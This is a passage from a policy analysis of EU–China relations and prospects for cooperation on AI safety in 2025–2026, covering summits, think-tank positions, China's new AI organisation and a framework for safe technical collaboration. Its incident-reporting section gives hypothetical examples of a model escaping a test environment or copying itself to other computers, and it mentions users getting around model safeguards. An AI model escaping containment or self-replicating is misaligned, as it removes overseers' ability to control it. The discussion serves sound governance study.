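- **Germany** pressed the Commission to seek lower tariffs on Chinese electric cars, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) reported in PISM's *EU-China Summit in Beijing* (2025). Friedrich Merz, chancellor from May, nevertheless took a tougher line on China than his predecessor, particularly on security.

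Only Britain, which is outside the EU, had a documented bilateral channel with China on AI in these months. In *China*, a written answer to Parliament, Foreign Office minister Catherine West (2025) said that British officials had been in regular contact with Chinese counterparts on AI safety since the Bletchley summit. On 20 May the two governments held a formal dialogue on AI in Beijing. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side, and Chris Jones, a Foreign Office science director, led the British side.

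China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that both sides supported "practical cooperation" and agreed to help developing countries build AI capacity. It is unclear whether they discussed the extreme risks of AI. The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China (2025), called the dialogue the two governments' first on AI and thought such risks might well have been on the agenda, but Britain had published no account of its own. The two governments held another AI dialogue in May 2026, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026).

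### Should Europe move closer to China?

Two weeks after the tariff announcement, Rym Momtaz (2025), in *Taking the Pulse*, put this question to seven specialists for Carnegie Europe, a think tank in Brussels. Georgios Papakonstantinou, a former Greek finance minister, gave the clearest yes. He called the United States a "global predator" and argued that de-risking now applied to Washington as much as to Beijing. He thought Europe should begin with climate and then negotiate on the harder subjects of trade, finance, data, critical minerals and AI. He believed the two sides could agree on "shared global governance norms" while accepting that their values differed. This view resembles the academic case made in 2020 for cooperation on AI, but he did not say which norms he had in mind for AI.

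In February, Chatham House made a more cautious case, arguing that Europeans could use their alignment with the United States on China as leverage. Its main example was ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. ASML had lost Chinese sales under export controls that Washington had pressed for. A tariff war would also make the European market more important to China, so Europe might win concessions in return for closer ties. Chatham House also mentioned AI governance as an area where Europe and China might fill the gap left by the United States. But it advised "great caution" and warned Europe not to swap one set of dependencies for another.

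Sander Tordoir, chief economist of the Centre for European Reform, doubted that China could offer Europe much economically. Both economies export more than they import, so both were looking for buyers. He argued that losing some exports to the United States would hurt European industry far less than a surge of Chinese cars and machines. According to the German Marshall Fund, Chinese exports to the EU rose by 8.3% in April, while those to the United States fell by 21%. This fits the fear that China was diverting goods to Europe but does not prove it, because exports to the EU had risen faster in March, before the largest American tariffs.

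Cecilia Malmström, a former EU trade commissioner, shared some of these worries but saw a way to increase trade. She thought that if China lifted its sanctions, Europeans would be willing to try to ratify the investment agreement that Parliament had frozen in 2021. China lifted its sanctions on MEPs soon afterwards, but the agreement was still frozen at the time of the July summit.

The war in Ukraine was perhaps the most serious obstacle to engaging China. Noah Barkin's *Europe Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) cited NATO leaders' description of China as a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war. Barkin wanted Europe to de-risk from both the United States and China and to work more closely with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Chatham House thought China's worry that the United States and Russia would grow closer might make it more helpful in reaching a peace settlement. That hope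 looked weaker by July, when Wang reportedly told Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative, that China could not accept a Russian defeat (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

Some opponents of a strategic turn to China were still open to bargaining with it. Barkin suggested keeping the EU market open to Chinese green technology if China restrained its exports and invested heavily in European production. Piotr Dzierżanowski of PISM opposed deeper economic ties for now, but accepted that closer cooperation would be "a must" if the Western alliance continued to deteriorate. Maaike Okano-Heijmans of the Dutch Clingendael Institute considered the option of letting ASML sell China more of its chipmaking machines, but judged it risky and unlikely to weaken China's drive for self-reliance.

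Few of these people considered whether their arguments applied to AI, and none of them discussed joint work on AI safety.

| Contribution (2025) | Advice on China | What it covered on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papakonstantinou, April | Move closer | AI as a subject for negotiation |
| Chatham House, February | Engage with great caution | AI governance, in passing, and chip controls |
| Malmström, April | Perhaps revive the investment agreement | Nothing; trade only |
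| Okano-Heijmans, April | Engage on specific problems, invest at home | Chip machines, but not AI itself |
| Dzierżanowski, April | Tactical rapprochement at most | Nothing; trade and politics |
| Tordoir, April | Defend European industry | Nothing; trade only |
| Zsuzsa Anna Ferenczy, April | Resist aligning with China | Nothing; trade and politics |
| Barkin, March and April | De-risk from both powers, bargain on trade | Nothing; trade and security |
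| The Diplomat, April | Balance trade with political distance | Chips, but not AI itself |

The economic objections would not rule out cooperation on AI safety. Sharing a warning about a dangerous model does not expose European companies to more Chinese imports, and exchanging test methods need not create a dependence like the one on rare earths. The objection about Russia is harder to answer, because some safety research is dual-use, and a government that shared it with China would have to consider whether it might reach Russia's armed forces.

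### The Beijing summit of 24 July

EU and Chinese leaders met in Beijing to mark fifty years of diplomatic relations. It was Brussels' turn to host, but Xi would not travel there. After the EU agreed to go to Beijing, China asked to cut the meeting from two days to one. In the weeks before the meeting, the EU had restricted Chinese companies' access to public tenders for medical equipment and put two Chinese banks on its Russia sanctions list. CSIS's *Red Light, Green Light* (2025) quotes China's ambassador to the EU, Cai Run, mocking the 2019 formula as a traffic light showing green, amber and red at once.

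The leaders agreed a joint statement on climate change and a mechanism to deal with bottlenecks in China's rare-earth exports. They issued no joint statement on AI, and their separate accounts treat it very differently.

*Xi Jinping Meets with President of the European Council António Costa* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records Xi offering the EU "policy communication and practical cooperation" on AI. The offer appears in a passage on multilateralism, shortly after climate change. Premier Li Qiang discussed AI in more commercial terms that afternoon. He listed it with the digital economy and green development as an emerging area in which to expand trade and investment ties, according to Xinhua's *Cooperation should be keynote of China-EU relations* (2025). Neither man is reported to have mentioned safety testing or extreme risks.

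The EU's press release in the European Council's *25th EU-China summit* (2025) does not mention AI. The EU named climate change as its example of a global challenge on which to work with China. On digital policy, it only complained that European companies had limited access to the Chinese market, that China's rules on data security and cross-border transfers were unclear, and that malicious cyber activity was coming from China. In the December 2023 press release, the EU had at least asked for fair treatment for AI.

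The leaders may have discussed AI despite this silence. If the Chinese accounts are accurate, Xi and Li both raised it. The Commission's press release on the 2023 digital dialogue had also omitted extreme AI risks, although Jourová had brought them up. Before the 2025 summit, the Commission listed "digital matters", which could include AI, among the subjects for discussion, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *President von der Leyen to discuss bilateral relations with China* (2025).

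Other evidence suggests that the EU side did not make AI a priority. In *Opening remarks by President António Costa at the meeting*, Costa (2025) told Xi that the EU wanted to work with China on climate, biodiversity, pandemic preparedness, food security, disaster reduction, debt relief and humanitarian aid. AI was not on his list. Meeting Li later that day, von der Leyen (2025) discussed only trade and climate in *Opening remarks by President von der Leyen with President Costa*. In her closing statement to the press, she added Russia's war but again left out AI, which she had mentioned both before and after the 2023 summit.

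The Chinese accounts support the same conclusion. The 2023 Chinese readout reported EU interest in cooperating on AI. Neither Chinese account from 2025 does, although both describe the EU leaders as eager to cooperate on climate. China had good reason to publicise a positive answer to Xi's offer, so he probably did not get a firm one.

The diplomatic calendar also fits this reading. In July the two sides held their sixth high-level dialogue on the environment and climate, but the overview by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists no digital dialogue after September 2023. When the EU's ambassador to China, Jorge Toledo, recalled the summit in a May 2026 speech, he mentioned trade, supply chains, Ukraine, global security and climate, but not AI (Toledo, 2026, *Opening Speech by European Union Ambassador to China Mr Jorge Toledo*).

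### The trade deal with Washington

The EU had little time to consider Xi's offer before it settled with the United States. The day before the Beijing summit, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, whose aims include countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* noted that the plan also envisaged threatening allies with penalties to get them to adopt American export restrictions. China published its own plan for global AI governance two days after the summit.

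On 27 July von der Leyen met Trump in Scotland and accepted a 15% tariff on most EU exports. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Watching China in Europe* (2025), Sabine Weyand, the Commission's top trade official, later admitted that the purpose was to keep the United States engaged in Ukraine and NATO. The EU never used its anti-coercion instrument, a law that lets it retaliate against economic pressure. A senior European diplomat told the Fund that a sufficient majority of member states had been ready to use it if the talks failed. If so, Europe had more legal and political means to resist than the outcome suggests, but its military dependence on the United States made using them dangerous.

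Europeans who hoped to use China as leverage against the United States gained little. CSIS argued that Beijing saw Europe as weak and offered it no major concessions, which convinced Europeans that China could not be a hedge against Washington. The EU had not made major concessions to China either.

On AI, the deal tied Europe more closely to the United States. In the joint statement setting out its terms on 21 August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to work with Washington on security requirements to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", a phrase the Commission had used in 2023 with China in mind.

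## Since the July 2025 summit: which kinds of AI safety cooperation Europe has debated

Two days after the Beijing summit, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China wanted to help coordinate the regulation of AI and to share its own advances, Reuters reported. He proposed a new international organisation for this. The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Much of the plan concerns infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries. One of its thirteen points is about safety, and it recommends that governments test AI for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies.

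EU institutions do not appear to have answered the plan formally, but European researchers, business groups and standards bodies have since discussed several specific kinds of cooperation. Tom Abram, who studies Chinese AI governance at the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, wrote in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026) that the real question was "where and how" to cooperate. He wanted Europe to work with China on AI governance, as it does on climate change. Others think Europe should focus on competing.

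### Europe and China's new AI organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China Observers' *China-US Algorithmic Cold War and Europe’s Strategic Dilemma* notes that no EU member joined them. By September WAICO had 38 members, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

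WAICO's council takes decisions and its secretariat carries them out. The council can also grant observer status, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), so some contact without membership may be possible.

European specialists disagree about how much WAICO matters. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argued that organisations like this gradually shape what governments accept as good practice by training officials and setting standards. He called Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thought WAICO had so far mostly grouped together projects that China already ran with individual countries. She also thought it could make Chinese models safer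 for everyone who uses them if it encouraged stricter testing. Studies have found that users can get around the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones.

The EU has meanwhile built its formal digital partnerships with countries other than China. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU reports ministerial meetings with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and, for the first time, Canada. The partnerships include joint research on AI.

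### Technical safety research

Parliament's dual-use warning of 2021 left open how to tell safe projects from unsafe ones. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a method. The 22 authors work mostly at British and North American institutions, and one is at CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris. Their case study is the United States and China, but their criteria would work equally well for Europe. They ask whether a joint project could:

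- advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, and so make dangerous abilities more widely available
- help the rival more than oneself
- reveal sensitive information about other strategic technology
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw

They then apply these questions to four areas of work.

| Area | What partners would share | A main danger |
|---|---|---|
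| Verification | Ways to check claims about an AI system or data centre | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weaknesses |
| Protocols | Written procedures, such as safety frameworks | A participant steers the rules to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Computing power and research software | A partner uses them to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Test methods help a rival bring out dangerous abilities |

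Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals, though they did not advise against the other two.

Suppose that European and Chinese engineers wanted to develop a way to check how much computing a company had used to train a model. The EU could use this because its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which gives the developer extra duties. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. An inspector therefore needs to know roughly how many chips ran, how fast and for how long.

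Counting operations does not make a model more capable, so the project should do little to advance AI anywhere. It should not help China disproportionately either, as long as inspectors check only what both sides have agreed to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this limit to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution.

Secrecy is harder to protect, because someone who visits a data centre to count chips may also notice how its owner guards them. A monitoring device that works without details of the chip's design could help. A partner could also sabotage the work by building in a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. The engineers could make such a flaw easier to find by publishing their code and paying outsiders to look for mistakes.

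A joint test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would require the testers to share methods for getting the most out of the model, and probably some knowledge of the weapons too. But it would measure an extreme AI risk much more directly than counting operations does. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation but left its benefits for later research, so the projects they rate safest are not necessarily the most useful. Methods for verifying an agreement, for example, are less useful while the EU and China have no agreement on advanced AI.

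In December 2025, an EU-funded exchange between European and Chinese think tanks published the collection *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (ed. di Carlo, 2025). It includes a paper by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS on "a pragmatic approach" to cooperation on frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In 2023, Arcesati had doubted that talks between governments would achieve much. The EU's ambassador to China wrote the foreword, but the EU did not endorse the papers.

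### Content labels and registries

Abram thought that Europe could learn from China about labelling AI-generated content. Since 2025 China has required most such content to carry a visible label and a mark in the file's metadata, which viewers normally do not see. The AI Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026. European and Chinese officials could compare how well their rules work, and engineers could agree on a common format so that a European website would recognise a video made with a Chinese model.

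If the engineers disclosed too much about how their software detects a hidden mark, forgers could learn to remove it. Police could also use a mark that identifies the user to find the person who made a satirical video. Abram himself says that the Chinese authorities regulate AI above all to keep society stable and preserve the Party's control over information. A common format could avoid identifying users by recording only that AI produced the file.

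Abram also recommended looking at China's registers of algorithms and AI models, which let officials see what companies have deployed. The registers mainly cover systems that the authorities think capable of "shaping public opinion" or "mobilizing society". He accepted that Europe could not copy them unchanged. A European register could instead list models by their ability to cause serious harm, which would make it more relevant to AI safety than to censorship.

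Labels are probably among the easiest subjects for the EU and China to discuss, since both already require them. They may help viewers recognise a fake speech, but they do little about extreme risks, such as a model helping with a cyberattack.

### Technical standards

Cooperation on standards has gone further than relations between the governments might suggest. In July 2026, China launched WAICO at a conference in Shanghai, and EU governments stayed out of it. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee writing Europe's AI standards, spoke at the same conference. CEN-CENELEC (2026), which represents European standards bodies, reported that he and his Chinese counterparts discussed each other's rules and possible cooperation on governance, testing and how standards are written.

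Jens Eskelund, who heads the EU's chamber of commerce in China, warned in Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) that two parallel sets of AI standards would raise costs for companies and limit where they could sell. He also wanted data security rules that let information move between Europe and China for legitimate business purposes. Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, named technological capacity and competitiveness as aims that Europe and China share in China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026). Both men were mainly interested in industry, but Ifri had argued in 2024 that common standards were also necessary for cooperation on safety.

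Standards mostly record what engineers already know, so the risk of leaks is low. Influence is a bigger concern. In China Economic Net's *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026), the chair of a security-standards group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, called China the group's largest partner. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese companies and officials have pushed standards that suit them through the ITU. World trade rules favour international standards over national ones, which helps China justify imposing these ITU standards on foreign companies in its market. But Bucknall and colleagues call such misuse "more the exception than the rule". The risk of misuse is also a reason for Europeans to attend the meetings, since China would have more influence without them.

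### Incident reporting

An incident report might describe a model that escaped from a test environment or helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. They could then decide how serious an incident must be to require a report, what the report should contain and who should receive it.

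The EU already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In July 2026, Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official speaking for the EU, said recent events had shown the need for "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". China's 2025 plan contains a similar idea, but neither side has publicly proposed a reporting arrangement with the other.

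A detailed report could be misused. If a model had found a new way into widely used software, the report would help attackers until someone fixed the flaw. Europeans have a particular reason to worry about this with China. Since 2021, companies there have had to report software vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western security researchers suspect that state hackers exploit these reports.

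The two sides could respond to this by sharing warnings without the technical details. One government could report that "a model of this type has started to copy itself to other computers" without explaining how, and the other would know to check its own systems. The warning would be useful only if officials trusted it, and a government might hide an embarrassing accident. Still, agreeing on common definitions beforehand would take little effort, and officials would not have to design a reporting form during an emergency.

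### Talks through the United Nations

The EU has been most willing to discuss AI alongside China in large UN meetings. More than 170 countries took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). The EU wanted such talks to be based on the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, an idea similar to the one von der Leyen proposed and Jourová took to Beijing in 2023.

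Viola did not mention China in his speech in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He warned against "a race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technology at any cost, and said the panel must be free of outside pressure. The dangers he cited included harm to children, attacks on power grids, AI's use of energy and water, and lost income for artists. Only the attacks on power grids come close to the extreme risks that Jourová raised.

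The panel's experts work from evidence they can publish, so governments need not hand over secrets. The main objection is about who shapes the rules. Caster argued that China prefers the parts of the UN system where states decide and tries to strengthen them against forums that include companies and civil society. The EU insisted in Geneva that companies and civil society must take part. Abram noted that although China officially wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, it is at least as active outside the UN, and WAICO is an obvious example.

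### The case for full competition

Even Abram, who supports cooperation, sees serious obstacles. Europeans associate Chinese AI with surveillance, and the AI Act restricts facial recognition in public and social scoring. Both sides see AI as an economic race, and Europeans disagree among themselves about how much to regulate.

He thinks the EU regulates AI mainly to protect citizens from abuses of power, especially by the state. Chinese law gives the state power to protect the social and political order from companies and individuals. This difference matters a great deal for a register of systems that influence public opinion, but much less for reliability tests.

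EU research policy also limits what scientists can do together. Since 2023 the Commission has excluded organisations based in China from "innovation actions" in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. These projects turn research into new products or services. The rule could stop partners from using EU support to develop a joint study of AI verification into a working product, though it would not by itself stop the study. The military links that MERICS found among Chinese co-authors help explain the caution.

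Janka Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations would go much further. In *Fighting Spirit*, she argues that Europe should embrace full-scale competition with China and try to win. She wants export restrictions on advanced technology and closer scrutiny of research ties, partly because the Chinese and Russian arms industries work together closely. She also wants to exclude Chinese companies from industries that Europe hopes to keep, such as wind energy and electric cars. Otherwise, she thinks, Europe could end up only consuming technology and following rules that others write.

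Oertel's best evidence is China's rare-earth controls of April 2025, which hurt Europe in a quarrel that was mainly with Washington. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year after Xi met Trump. Oertel also points out that the licensing system lets Beijing collect information about European supply chains and their weak points. A badly designed system for reporting AI incidents could do the same, which is a good reason to keep companies' confidential details out of incident reports.

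Oertel does not separate safety research from other research. Her argument is strong against joint work on chips or more capable models, but weaker against a shared definition of an AI incident. A government could accept both that definition and her industrial policy.

Trade disputes remained pressing in 2026. In June, Euronews reported that the EU was making a new attempt to get "tangible" results from China, with an October deadline.

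### Events from June to November 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored them on 1 July. China Daily (2026) reported that three days after the withdrawal, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models. She called such models "a shared global challenge", but her message was that partners could trust Europe.

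Blablová thought that Washington's rapidly changing rules on access to Anthropic's models could make China look to other countries like the more stable and predictable partner, but she did not advise Europe to turn to China. The Indonesian analyst Ronny Sasmita wrote in China Observers that Europe may rely more on the United States if it reduces its reliance on Chinese technology without building more of its own.

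In September, members of the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups and can only advise the EU, met their Chinese counterparts in Hangzhou. A Chinese state news site reported the meeting in *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026). Vasco De Mello, from the employers' group, said that AI risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. Luka Bogdan, from the civil society group, warned that the consequences would be unforeseeable if AI got out of control. Jourová had raised extreme risks with Chinese counterparts three years earlier.

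Denis Jeambrun, from the workers' group, suggested cooperation on basic research, robotics and chip production. The Commission's de-risking policy would make chips a difficult place to start.

Later that month, US and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns before a summit in Washington, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents, as AFP reported in Euractiv's *China und die USA wollen nach dem Gipfeltreffen einen „Kommunikationskanal* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control.

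On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither China nor the United States signed.
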